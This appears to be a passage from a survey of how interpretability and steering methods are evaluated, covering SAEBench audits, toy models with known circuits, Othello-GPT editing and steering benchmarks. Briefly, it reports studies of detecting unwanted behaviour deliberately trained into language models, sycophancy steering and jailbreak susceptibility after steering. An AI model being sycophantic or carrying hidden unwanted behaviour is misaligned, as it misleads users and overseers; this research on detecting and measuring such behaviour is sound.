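The Matryoshka SAE scored best on SCR, TPP and RAVEL in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, at the usual sparsity of roughly 40 to 200 active features per token. It learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time, but reconstructs vectors slightly less accurately than some other designs. The original design, the ReLU SAE, came last on all three tests. The Matryoshka SAE was the only design whose scores on these kinds of tests generally improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues think that larger dictionaries of other designs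 split a concept into fragments, so deleting a fixed number of features removes less of it. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, however, the Matryoshka SAE had no advantage on SCR, which they attribute to that model's weaker representations of professions and similar concepts.

The ranking has since become harder to rely on. David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and advises against using SCR or TPP. When he deleted 50 or more features, TPP fell during training for every SAE he tested, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. SCR fell during training for two of four SAEs even when he deleted only ten features.

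He also built artificial vectors out of known features to compare each score with how well an SAE had recovered those features. With ten deletions, TPP had almost no correlation with how well the SAE matched the true features (a rank correlation of −0.03). For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with ten deletions but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten deletions, a perfect SAE, made from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

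SAEBench's version of RAVEL was more reliable than SCR and TPP. On a widely used Gemma SAE, its Disentangle score averaged 0.706 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and it was one of the few measures that could detect differences between close variants of the Matryoshka design. The Matryoshka SAE's lead on RAVEL is therefore stronger evidence than its leads on SCR and TPP. SAEs still trail methods trained for the purpose, as Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 by combining multitask DAS with a learned mask. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against known features, because RAVEL requires a language model that can answer questions about entities such as Paris, and his artificial vectors don't come from one.

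## Toy tasks and models whose mechanism is known

Chanin could check SAE scores against the true features because he had built the vectors himself. Researchers have no such ground truth for an ordinary language model, so when a patch in GPT-2 scores highly, they can't check whether it changed the variable they had in mind or something else that gives the same answers on the test prompts. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

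Researchers have often used the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues identified by hand in GPT-2 small as ground truth. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *INTERPBENCH* by replacing each component's activation with its value on another sentence. Components in the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for most components outside it, but some outside had a larger effect than some inside. The first MLP, which Wang and colleagues did not study, changed the answer 99.9% of the time, yet the usual ground truth excludes it, so a method that finds this MLP is marked down.

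Researchers can instead test an intervention on a network built so that they know the correct result in advance. They can compile a program into its weights, train it to follow a chosen circuit, or train it on a world whose rules they know completely.

### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformers without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that act on each token separately become MLPs, and operations that gather information from other positions become attention heads. The compiler also labels what each dimension of the residual stream represents.

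One of their programs computes, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled model has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input (the letter, its position and some constants), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP sets `is_x` to 1 wherever the letter is an x. The second attention layer averages `is_x` over the current and earlier positions and writes the result into `frac_prevs`. The last MLP does nothing, and the output is the value of `frac_prevs`.

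The program therefore determines what each patch should do. Take "x x c x" as the source, which differs from the base only in its second letter, and patch one value at that position:

| Value copied at the second letter | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| `is_x`, after the first MLP | 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 |
| The letter itself, after the first MLP | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| `frac_prevs`, after the second attention layer | 1, 1, 1/3, 1/2 |

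After the first MLP, a probe could tell with perfect accuracy whether the letter is an x from either `is_x` or the letter's embedding. But the next layer reads only `is_x`, so patching the embedding at that point has no effect. A researcher can see this in the code, but would have to infer it from the patching results in a trained network.

Compiled models are easier to read than trained ones partly because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by learning a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. Another program, which sorts numbers, computes `target_pos`, the place where each number belongs, and its compiled model stores this with a separate dimension for each possible place. After compression the model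 still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to store the place as a single number, and its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiler's labels no longer described the model's representations exactly, and accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns DAS around. DAS freezes the network and searches for where a variable is. IIT fixes the place in advance and trains the network until the variable is there. The researcher assigns each variable $V$ of a program $H$ to a set of components $\Pi(V)$ in the network $N$. Both then undergo the same swap between a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, and the loss penalises any difference between their outputs:

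$$L_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't test components that the researcher hasn't matched to a variable in the program, even though they can affect the output. Suppose the program computes $3x$ and then adds 2. A hypothetical network has a component A that holds $3x$, as the researcher intended, and two unmatched components, B holding $x$ and C holding $-x$. It outputs $A + B + C + 2$. With a base input of 1, the network correctly outputs 5. Replacing A with its value from a source input of 4 gives $12 + 1 - 1 + 2 = 14$, as the program predicts. Accuracy and IIA are both perfect. But replacing B with its value from the source gives $3 + 4 - 1 + 2 = 8$, although B is supposed to have no effect on the output.

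Gupta and colleagues' strict version adds a second loss. It swaps a component $U$ that has no assigned variable and penalises the network if its output differs from the correct answer $y_b$:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

A third loss trains the network to give the right answer when there is no intervention. InterpBench, the resulting benchmark, contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 are based on programs that Tracr compiled and one is based on a simplified IOI circuit. The networks have more attention heads than the compiled originals, so that some heads lie outside the circuit.

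To validate the method, Gupta and colleagues examined 16 of the program-based models. All reached 100% IIA on held-out inputs. Swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output, and even the most influential one changed it only 9% of the time. Versions they trained without the strict loss also reached 100% IIA, but in many of them components outside the circuit had large effects.

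The evidence that these circuits are correct is weaker under other interventions. Replacing components outside the circuit with their averages, one at a time, had little effect, but setting them to zero sometimes changed the output. In one model, at least one outside component changed every output when set to zero. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but they also point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Outputs changed more when they ablated everything outside the circuit at once. With averages as the replacement, none of the letter-counting model's outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and 84% stayed within 0.25, a wide margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. The training had tested outside components only one at a time. For the 69 models added later, it swapped a random half of them together, which discourages components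 from compensating for one another.

### How circuit-finding methods ranked

When a model's circuit is known, researchers can grade a method by how well it identifies the circuit's connections. Gupta and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

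They compared five methods. ACDC works backwards through the network, patching connections and discarding those with little effect. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over components, or over connections in its edgewise version. The other two were edge attribution patching (EAP) and the variant that averages gradients over several steps. ACDC came out on top, though not clearly ahead of everything else:

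| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher on a random pair of models | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, averaged gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP, plain | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

An earlier comparison, based largely on hand-found circuits, had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. However, Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in the InterpBench models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. Plain EAP and subnetwork probing both depend on gradients, so they may have ranked low partly because of how the test models were trained.

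### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Researchers can also train a network without prescribing its mechanism, using data from a world they know completely. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which a player traps lines of the opponent's discs and flips their colour. The model, Othello-GPT, received only sequences of moves such as "C4", not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

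A nonlinear probe could read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. To flip a disc from white to black, for example, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the edit at each later layer because the model partly restored the original board between edits.

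The rules of Othello determine which moves would be legal on the edited board. If $N$ moves are legal, the score compares them with the model's top $N$ moves after the intervention and counts the false positives and false negatives. If C4, D3 and E6 are legal and the model's top three are C4, D3 and F5, then F5 is a false positive and E6 is a false negative, so the score is 2. The baseline scores the model's predictions without the intervention against the same edited board.

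| Edit | Average errors, no edit | Average errors, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc, board unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a linear direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a linear direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each row averages 1,000 cases. Since every wrong move counts twice, 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in 17 edits. The unreachable boards matter because the model can't have memorised what to play on them. The baseline is weak because it doesn't show what an equally large random edit would do, but such an edit is unlikely to produce exactly the right set of moves out of 60.

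The last two rows come from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). Linear probes had reached only about 75% accuracy at reading whether a square was black, white or empty, and Li and colleagues had concluded that the board representation was nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and a single vector addition was enough to edit the model's representation of the board. Researchers had known the true board state but had been wrong about how the model stored it.

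The rules of Othello also don't show how the model chooses its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through the game, the model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. They suspect that it uses a simpler shortcut when the board is crowded. Editing the model's board representation still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model chooses moves only through that representation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language models that they trained on Othello, but their evidence comes from reading representations, not editing them.

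### What an answer key makes it possible to score

The simplest benefit of knowing the mechanism is being able to count a method's mistakes. Suppose a network has 20 components, 5 of which do the task, and a method selects 6, including 4 of the right ones. Its precision is $4/6 = 67\%$, its recall is $4/5 = 80\%$, and its false positive rate is $2/15 = 13\%$. These numbers can't be calculated from faithfulness, because a circuit with two superfluous components may reproduce the model's behaviour as well as one without them.

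When a model's mechanism is known, researchers can also check whether a method found the right variable. In the letter-counting model, they can compare a learned direction with the one that holds `is_x` by taking the squared cosine between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same up to sign and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Finally, researchers can measure how often a method confirms a hypothesis they know is false. For example, the networks trained without the strict loss all had perfect scores when measured by IIA alone. Sutter and colleagues' untrained networks revealed a similar problem, but a network with a known algorithm also allows a fairer test that compares a false algorithm with a true one.

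### A minimal toy benchmark

A small invented benchmark can include all these checks. The input is six letters drawn from w, x, y and z, and the output is the number of x's minus the number of y's. The program counts the x's ($n_x$), counts the y's ($n_y$) and subtracts. The researcher compiles the program, or trains a network on it with the strict version of IIT, and tests whether each method can find $n_x$. If the model is compiled, the researcher should first rotate its representation at random, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, so that a method can't succeed just by reading off single dimensions.

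Take "x x y z w w" as the base and "x x x x y y" as the source. Their ordinary answers are 1 and 2. The possible results of a patch are:

| What the patch copies | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| $n_x$ | $4 - 1 = 3$ |
| $n_y$ | $2 - 2 = 0$ |
| The finished answer | 2 |
| The total $n_x + n_y$, under a false algorithm | $6 - 2 \times 1 = 4$ |

The last row is the wrong-variable control. Its algorithm computes the total number of x's and y's and then subtracts twice the number of y's. This gives the right answer on every input, so ordinary accuracy can't rule it out, but the network doesn't work that way. A linear method with one dimension can't make it fit. If the two counts lie along perpendicular directions of equal scale, swapping along a unit direction $(a, b)$ changes the output by

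$$(a - b)(a\,\Delta n_x + b\,\Delta n_y)$$

where $\Delta$ is the source's count minus the base's. The false algorithm requires a change of $\Delta n_x + \Delta n_y$ on every pair. That is possible only if $a = b$, and then the output doesn't change at all. The true variable needs only $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. A more flexible method that scores well on both algorithms is supplying some of the computation itself.

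For the random-direction control, the researcher patches a random subspace of the same size at the same site. This control is easy to beat in a wide network. For example, if the output depends linearly on a vector of 64 numbers, patching one random direction transfers on average 1/64 of the effect of copying the whole vector. The test is harder if the random directions are chosen from those in which the activations vary most.

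The researcher should keep only pairs for which all five predictions differ, and hold some back for the final score. The held-out set should include counts that never appeared in training, such as sources with five x's, as well as new pairs of familiar inputs, because Sutter and colleagues' map failed on new names.

### Whether toy results transfer

Lindner and colleagues themselves raised many of the objections to compiled models. Such models will always be simpler than trained ones and are more likely to fit interpretability researchers' existing ideas, so a method can succeed by exploiting these properties. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists further oddities, including surplus layers and unusually large embeddings. InterpBench's models have weights that look much more natural, but each model still performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues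 did not test SAEs on them because the models have too few features for the results to mean much.

The tasks are also easy. Many of the tasks added later to InterpBench apply one function to each number, such as squaring it or adding 1. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of the benchmark's circuits to grade AI agents that explain what components do. Those circuits have 163 annotated components in total, an average of just under two per circuit.

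Researchers can test interpretability methods on language models deliberately trained to have some unwanted behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how easily methods detect the behaviour depends strongly on the training recipe, even among models that display it equally strongly. The behaviour was often harder to detect after more realistic training than after the standard recipe, which adds it to a finished model. A high success rate on such models may therefore reflect the recipe more than the method.

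There is little direct evidence on rankings, but MIB (Mueller et al.) provides some. It scored the same methods on a model with a known IOI circuit, using AUROC (higher is better), and on pretrained models doing the IOI task, using CMD (lower is better).

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, plain | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
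| EAP, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

On the known circuit, information flow routes, a method that compares vectors without intervening, tied with one of the best methods for pretrained models, but it barely beat random on Qwen. Exact patching, which ran on fewer examples, was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit.

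Across all eleven entries scored on these three models, including the random one, the ranking on the known circuit has a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the ranking on Qwen. Its correlation with the GPT-2 ranking is only about 0.1, but rises to about 0.5 when exact patching is left out. The Qwen and GPT-2 rankings correlate at about 0.6, so on this evidence the toy model predicted Qwen's ranking about as well as GPT-2 did. These results cover one toy model and one task, and another toy benchmark might give a different answer. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, plain EAP came last and ACDC, which also patches connections, came first.

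Lindner and colleagues call toy tasks a minimum bar, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover a circuit in these tiny models won't give faithful results in large ones. This is the usual defence of toy tasks, and it doesn't require method rankings to transfer to large models. It is a good reason to distrust a method that confirms the false algorithm in the letter-difference task, because nothing about a larger model would make that mistake less likely. It is a weaker reason to reject plain EAP, whose failure may come from InterpBench's unusually small gradients. Lindner and colleagues concede that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have. Before rejecting a method on a toy result, researchers can train an ordinary network of the same size on the same task and check whether the cause of the failure is present there too.

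## Scoring steering by effect, coherence and side effects

Most of the tests so far have a right answer. After the France patch, for example, "Tokyo" either has the top logit or it doesn't. Steering can usually succeed in many ways. If a researcher steers a model towards coffee and asks it to describe a holiday, many different replies would count as a success, so checking a single next token isn't enough. The reply also has to stay readable. Steering too strongly makes a model repeat the concept until the text is meaningless, so a score based only on the concept's presence can be high even when the text is useless.

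### Counting the concept and rating the text

Bhalla and colleagues score steered text in four ways:

- Intervention success rate is the share of outputs that mention the topic. For a topic such as chess, a program can simply search for the word.
- Intervened token probability is the probability the model gives to words about the topic. It can rise even if the model happens not to pick any of them.
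- Coherence is whether the text is grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt, as rated by another model, Llama 3.1 8B.
- Perplexity is how poorly a separate language model predicts the text. If that model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

Perplexity is an unreliable measure of coherence because repetitive text can have lower perplexity than good prose. One steered output, for example, got stuck on "a sequence that is a sequence that is". After a few repetitions, a language model can predict each next word of such a loop with high probability.

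The researchers steered GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B towards ten topics, including coffee, yoga, snow and New York. They used 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite dad joke, because a model can't reasonably mention a topic like unicorns when solving an integral. They call the results a kind of upper bound because they made the topics and prompts as easy as they could.

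Since strength settings aren't comparable across methods, Bhalla and colleagues plotted success against the relative size of the edit (the normalised edit distance). Success rose with the size of the edit and then levelled off. For edits of the same size, the logit lens and the tuned lens (a version with an extra trained transformation) usually succeeded most often. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the SAEs' results to poor labels, since a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes turned out to encode beans. The choice of topics probably helped the lenses too, because the success test searched for the same word the lens had promoted.

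The results were worse once coherence counted. Among outputs within one point of the unsteered model's average coherence, the two lenses succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time, and most other methods had a poorer tradeoff between success and coherence. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods. That comparison excluded GPT-2 small because it isn't trained to follow instructions. The test slightly disadvantaged prompting, because each output was only 30 tokens long and the prompted models often hadn't reached the topic by then.

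These conclusions depend on the automatic coherence ratings, so people checked them by rating 100 outputs from each model without knowing the automatic scores. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.94 for Llama-3-8B, 0.80 for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and 0.71 for GPT-2 small. That is good enough for comparing averages, but individual ratings can be unreliable. The automatic judge gave a 5 to both a readable passage about practising yoga for seven years and one that ended by repeating "initially" over and over.

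### AxBench's single score

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on a far wider range of concepts, 500 for each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the labels of published SAE features. For each concept, another language model wrote texts containing it, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples, some with the concept and some without.

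The steered model then answered ordinary instructions, and a judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporated the concept ($C$), how well it related to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer rated (2, 1, 1) scores $3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2$, while one rated (2, 2, 0) scores 0, although both have an ordinary average of 1.33. But the formula treats the three ratings as interchangeable, so an answer that shows the concept faintly and is perfectly relevant, (1, 2, 2), scores 1.5, the same as one that shows the concept strongly and is weakly relevant, (2, 1, 2).

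Steering strength must also be chosen fairly. Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions for each concept, used five to pick the best strength, and scored the method on the other five. Some later work skips this split. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, for instance, reports each concept's highest score over all strengths, which favours methods with more settings to try.

Prompting scored highest in the original comparison, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that edit representations, only ReFT-r1 was competitive. It learns a single direction, trained both to detect the concept and to produce it. SAEs scored below even the difference in means. The table gives the layer 20 scores collected in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), with the original entries above the later ones.

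| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Difference in means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.71 | – |
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| RePS, one vector (trained on preferences) | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| HyperSteer (a network that writes the edit) | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| A-PSR (imitates prompting at every layer) | 0.87 | 1.12 |

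These averages are easier to read as success rates. An answer with no zero rating scores between 1 and 2, so an average of $s$ means that between $s/2$ and $s$ of the answers had no zero rating. That is 8% to 15% of answers for the SAE features on the small model, and 37% to 73% for prompting.

The practical floor is above zero because some answers contain the concept by chance. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) scored three models without steering and got about 0.16. They used a different judge and mostly different models, so their figure can't be subtracted from those in the table.

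*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the case against SAEs based on their low scores. Using SAE features selected and labelled with supervision, it came close to AxBench's LoRA score, though LoRA itself scored below prompting. This fits the complaint about the coffee feature and suggests that much of the original shortfall came from picking the wrong feature. But SAEs are appealing partly because nobody has to collect labelled examples for each concept, and supervised selection gives up that advantage.

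Experimenters cut answers off at a fixed number of tokens, and a judge may mistake the missing ending for a lack of fluency. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) therefore rewrote the AxBench instructions to tell the judge to ignore where an answer stops. The judge's ranking of methods did match the human ranking when Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 answers. In their automatic scores, prompting also beat every steering method on AxBench, including their own.

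### Learning from what a prompt does

A-PSR, the best method in the table, came from studying why prompting works so well. Heyman and Vandeputte ran a model on the same answer twice, with and without the steering instruction in front of it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is the edit that the prompt makes. Unlike ordinary steering, which adds the same vector everywhere, the prompt changed the activations most at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could have gone another way, and barely changed them elsewhere.

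Their replacement keeps one direction $z$ per layer but lets a small probe set the strength at each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\,z$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the edit has no effect wherever the probe's output is negative. The A-PSR version applies an edit like this at every layer and is trained to bring the activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces.

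The steering method beat prompting on AxBench because its answers expressed more of the concept. On Gemma-2-2B, those answers were also noticeably less relevant to the instruction. A user might well prefer the prompted answers, and the overall score would not show that.

### Comparing methods at equal coherence

Combining effect and coherence into a single score fixes how much coherence a method may trade for effect. The alternative is to compare effects at the same level of coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte did this for three character traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), with one judge rating the trait and another rating coherence out of 100. They found steering strengths that put coherence just above and just below the target, then interpolated to estimate the trait score at the target. For example, if one strength gives a coherence of 84 and a trait score of 70, and a slightly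 higher strength gives 76 and 90, the estimated trait score at a coherence of 80 is 80.

They used two targets, a coherence of 80 and whatever coherence prompting achieved on the same model.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, at 80 | Llama-3.1-8B, at prompting's level | Qwen2.5-7B, at 80 | Qwen2.5-7B, at prompting's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 50 | 30 | 75 | 35 |
| PSR, one layer | 99 | 75 | 83 | 61 |
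| PSR, every layer | 99 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| Prompting | – | 96 | – | 72 |

When matched to prompting on coherence, single-layer PSR scored below prompting on both models. It seems to beat prompting on both at a coherence of 80, but prompting's text was more coherent than that. At matched coherence, the version of PSR that edits every layer did about as well as prompting on Llama and better on Qwen. A constant vector at every layer, trained in the same way, scored 91 and 84 at prompting's coherence, so varying the strength from token to token was not the main reason for the all-layer version's results.

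Xenos and colleagues use a looser rule for personality and emotion. They take the strongest effect among settings that keep both fluency and relevance above 85%. This is simpler, but it doesn't distinguish a method at 86% from one at 99%.

Researchers don't need a judge to score the effect when a program can check the result. Heyman and Vandeputte used a script to check instructions about format, such as a required number of sections. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting got 86% right, compared with 72% for the best steering method alone. Combining a prompt with a steering method, single-layer PSR, reached 93% with almost no loss of coherence.

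### What happens to the model's other abilities

Steering can damage more than relevance and fluency. A model steered towards cheerfulness might get worse at arithmetic or start to answer dangerous requests. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models with SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics. It includes the three AxBench ratings and tests of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness, refusal and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The slower tests cover 50 of the 500 concepts.

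The loss on each metric is the unsteered model's result minus the steered model's. Eleven of these losses are put on a common scale and averaged, and the average is plotted against the concept rating as the steering strength rises. Stronger effects generally come with larger average losses. A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.2 points on the small model and 1.3 on the larger one, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12. No steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage.

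An average loss of 0.12 could come from all eleven metrics falling by 12% of their range, or from one falling by its whole range and the others by about 3% each. The ranking of methods changed from metric to metric, so anyone choosing a method for a particular use needs the results for each metric.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether steering learned from English examples works on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for six of the methods on Gemma-2-2B. The first three columns show changes in the 0–2 ratings on English prompts, and the last shows the share of the overall AxBench gain that remains in the other languages.

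| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed one-line prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The two prompts' scores differ by more than those of many of the steering methods. A paper that reports beating "prompting" may therefore have beaten a weak prompt, so it should include the prompt's wording. The effect alone is also a poor test of whether steering transfers, as the last row shows. In the other languages, difference-in-means steering added as much of the concept as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

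FaithSteer-BENCH, a 2026 benchmark by Ding and colleagues, measures some of the same things with a focus on deployment. According to Yang and colleagues, it measures control under normal conditions, whether the model keeps its abilities, and how well both hold up when conditions change. It tests each method at one calibrated strength and leaves out side effects on safety and language quality. Testing at one strength makes sense for a team about to deploy a model at that setting, but it is less suitable for ranking methods because the order can reverse at another setting, as with PSR and prompting above.

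### Scoring 67 behaviours against each other

Standard tests detect damage only to the abilities they cover. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked more systematically for changes in style and conduct. They listed 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, giving examples and detecting harmful intent, steered three models towards each one, and scored every output on all 67.

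They first found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text did not degenerate. Perplexity could rise by at most 20%, and at least 30% of the content had to be unique, to catch repetitive loops that perplexity misses. Within that range they tried five strengths, with four outputs for each of 96 prompts. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated the outputs, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

For each prompt they fitted a straight line to the ratings as the strength changed. The average slope for steering behaviour $i$ and rating behaviour $j$ is $M_{ij}$, and multiplying it by the width $w_i$ of the range gives the total change:

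$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

If the empathy rating rises linearly from 2.0 to 2.4 as the steering strength increases from −0.04 to 0.04, the slope is 5 and $\Delta$ is $0.08 \times 5 = 0.4$.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Most of the side effects were closely related, and a single pattern, in which the model becomes either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects, even though longer answers leave more room for examples and explanations.

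The effects often ran in only one direction. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict opposite effects, and even the best version of it explained at most 23% of the variation. We therefore can't assume, as is common, that perpendicular vectors won't interfere. Similarity to the refusal direction didn't correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal, so a low similarity isn't evidence that a steering vector is safe.

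Ong and colleagues had more success with a prediction that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. From unsteered text, they learned a linear map $W$ from the steered layer to a later one, and a probe $r_j$ that measures behaviour $j$ there. The predicted effect of steering along $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is $(W v_i) \cdot r_j$. Among the largest predicted side effects, this method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for finding the largest effects. Knowing which behaviours tend to change regardless of which one is steered worked better for that, but it requires measurements of steered text.

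All these figures depend on the judge's accuracy. A second judge from another company gave very similar ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Agreement with a human rater was much weaker. One of the researchers rated outputs for 15 behaviours, starting from drafts written by a language model, and the judge reached the agreed standard (a rank correlation of 0.70) on only four. It did well on empathy and on detecting harmful intent. Two language models can agree because they share a bias, so the human comparison should count for more, even though one rater and 20 items per behaviour are too few for firm conclusions.

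### Random directions as a control

Even a clean effect with few side effects doesn't show that the steering vector represents the concept, because many other directions might have had the same effect. The usual control is to steer along random directions. Ong and colleagues found that this changed their ratings by only about 0.007 points, but they tried just six combinations with one random seed.

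Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined this control in detail in *SteerCheck*. They used the average difference between paired examples to steer Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. They measured the effect as the change in the logit contrast between the two possible answers, averaged over 128 questions.

Their comparison does not give every direction the same length. One direction can disturb the output far more than another of equal length, so they adjusted each until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, a KL divergence of about 0.1. They never looked at the sycophancy results while doing so. The real vector's effect was 4.23. They compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds:

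| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Number at or above 4.23 | Share with a cosine of 0.5 or more to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Built from the same pairs, with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The purely random directions had an average effect of 1.12, over a quarter of the real direction's effect. Disturbing this model at all made it less sycophantic, so part of the real direction's effect is unrelated to the concept.

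The random-sign directions are the hardest controls for the real direction to outperform. To make one, the researchers take the difference within each pair of examples, randomly flip the sign of about half of these differences, and average the results. This is supposed to remove the concept and keep everything else about the data. The real direction had an effect of 4.23. Counting it, five of 321 directions had an effect at least that large, which gives a p-value of 0.016 and narrowly misses the preset threshold of 0.01.

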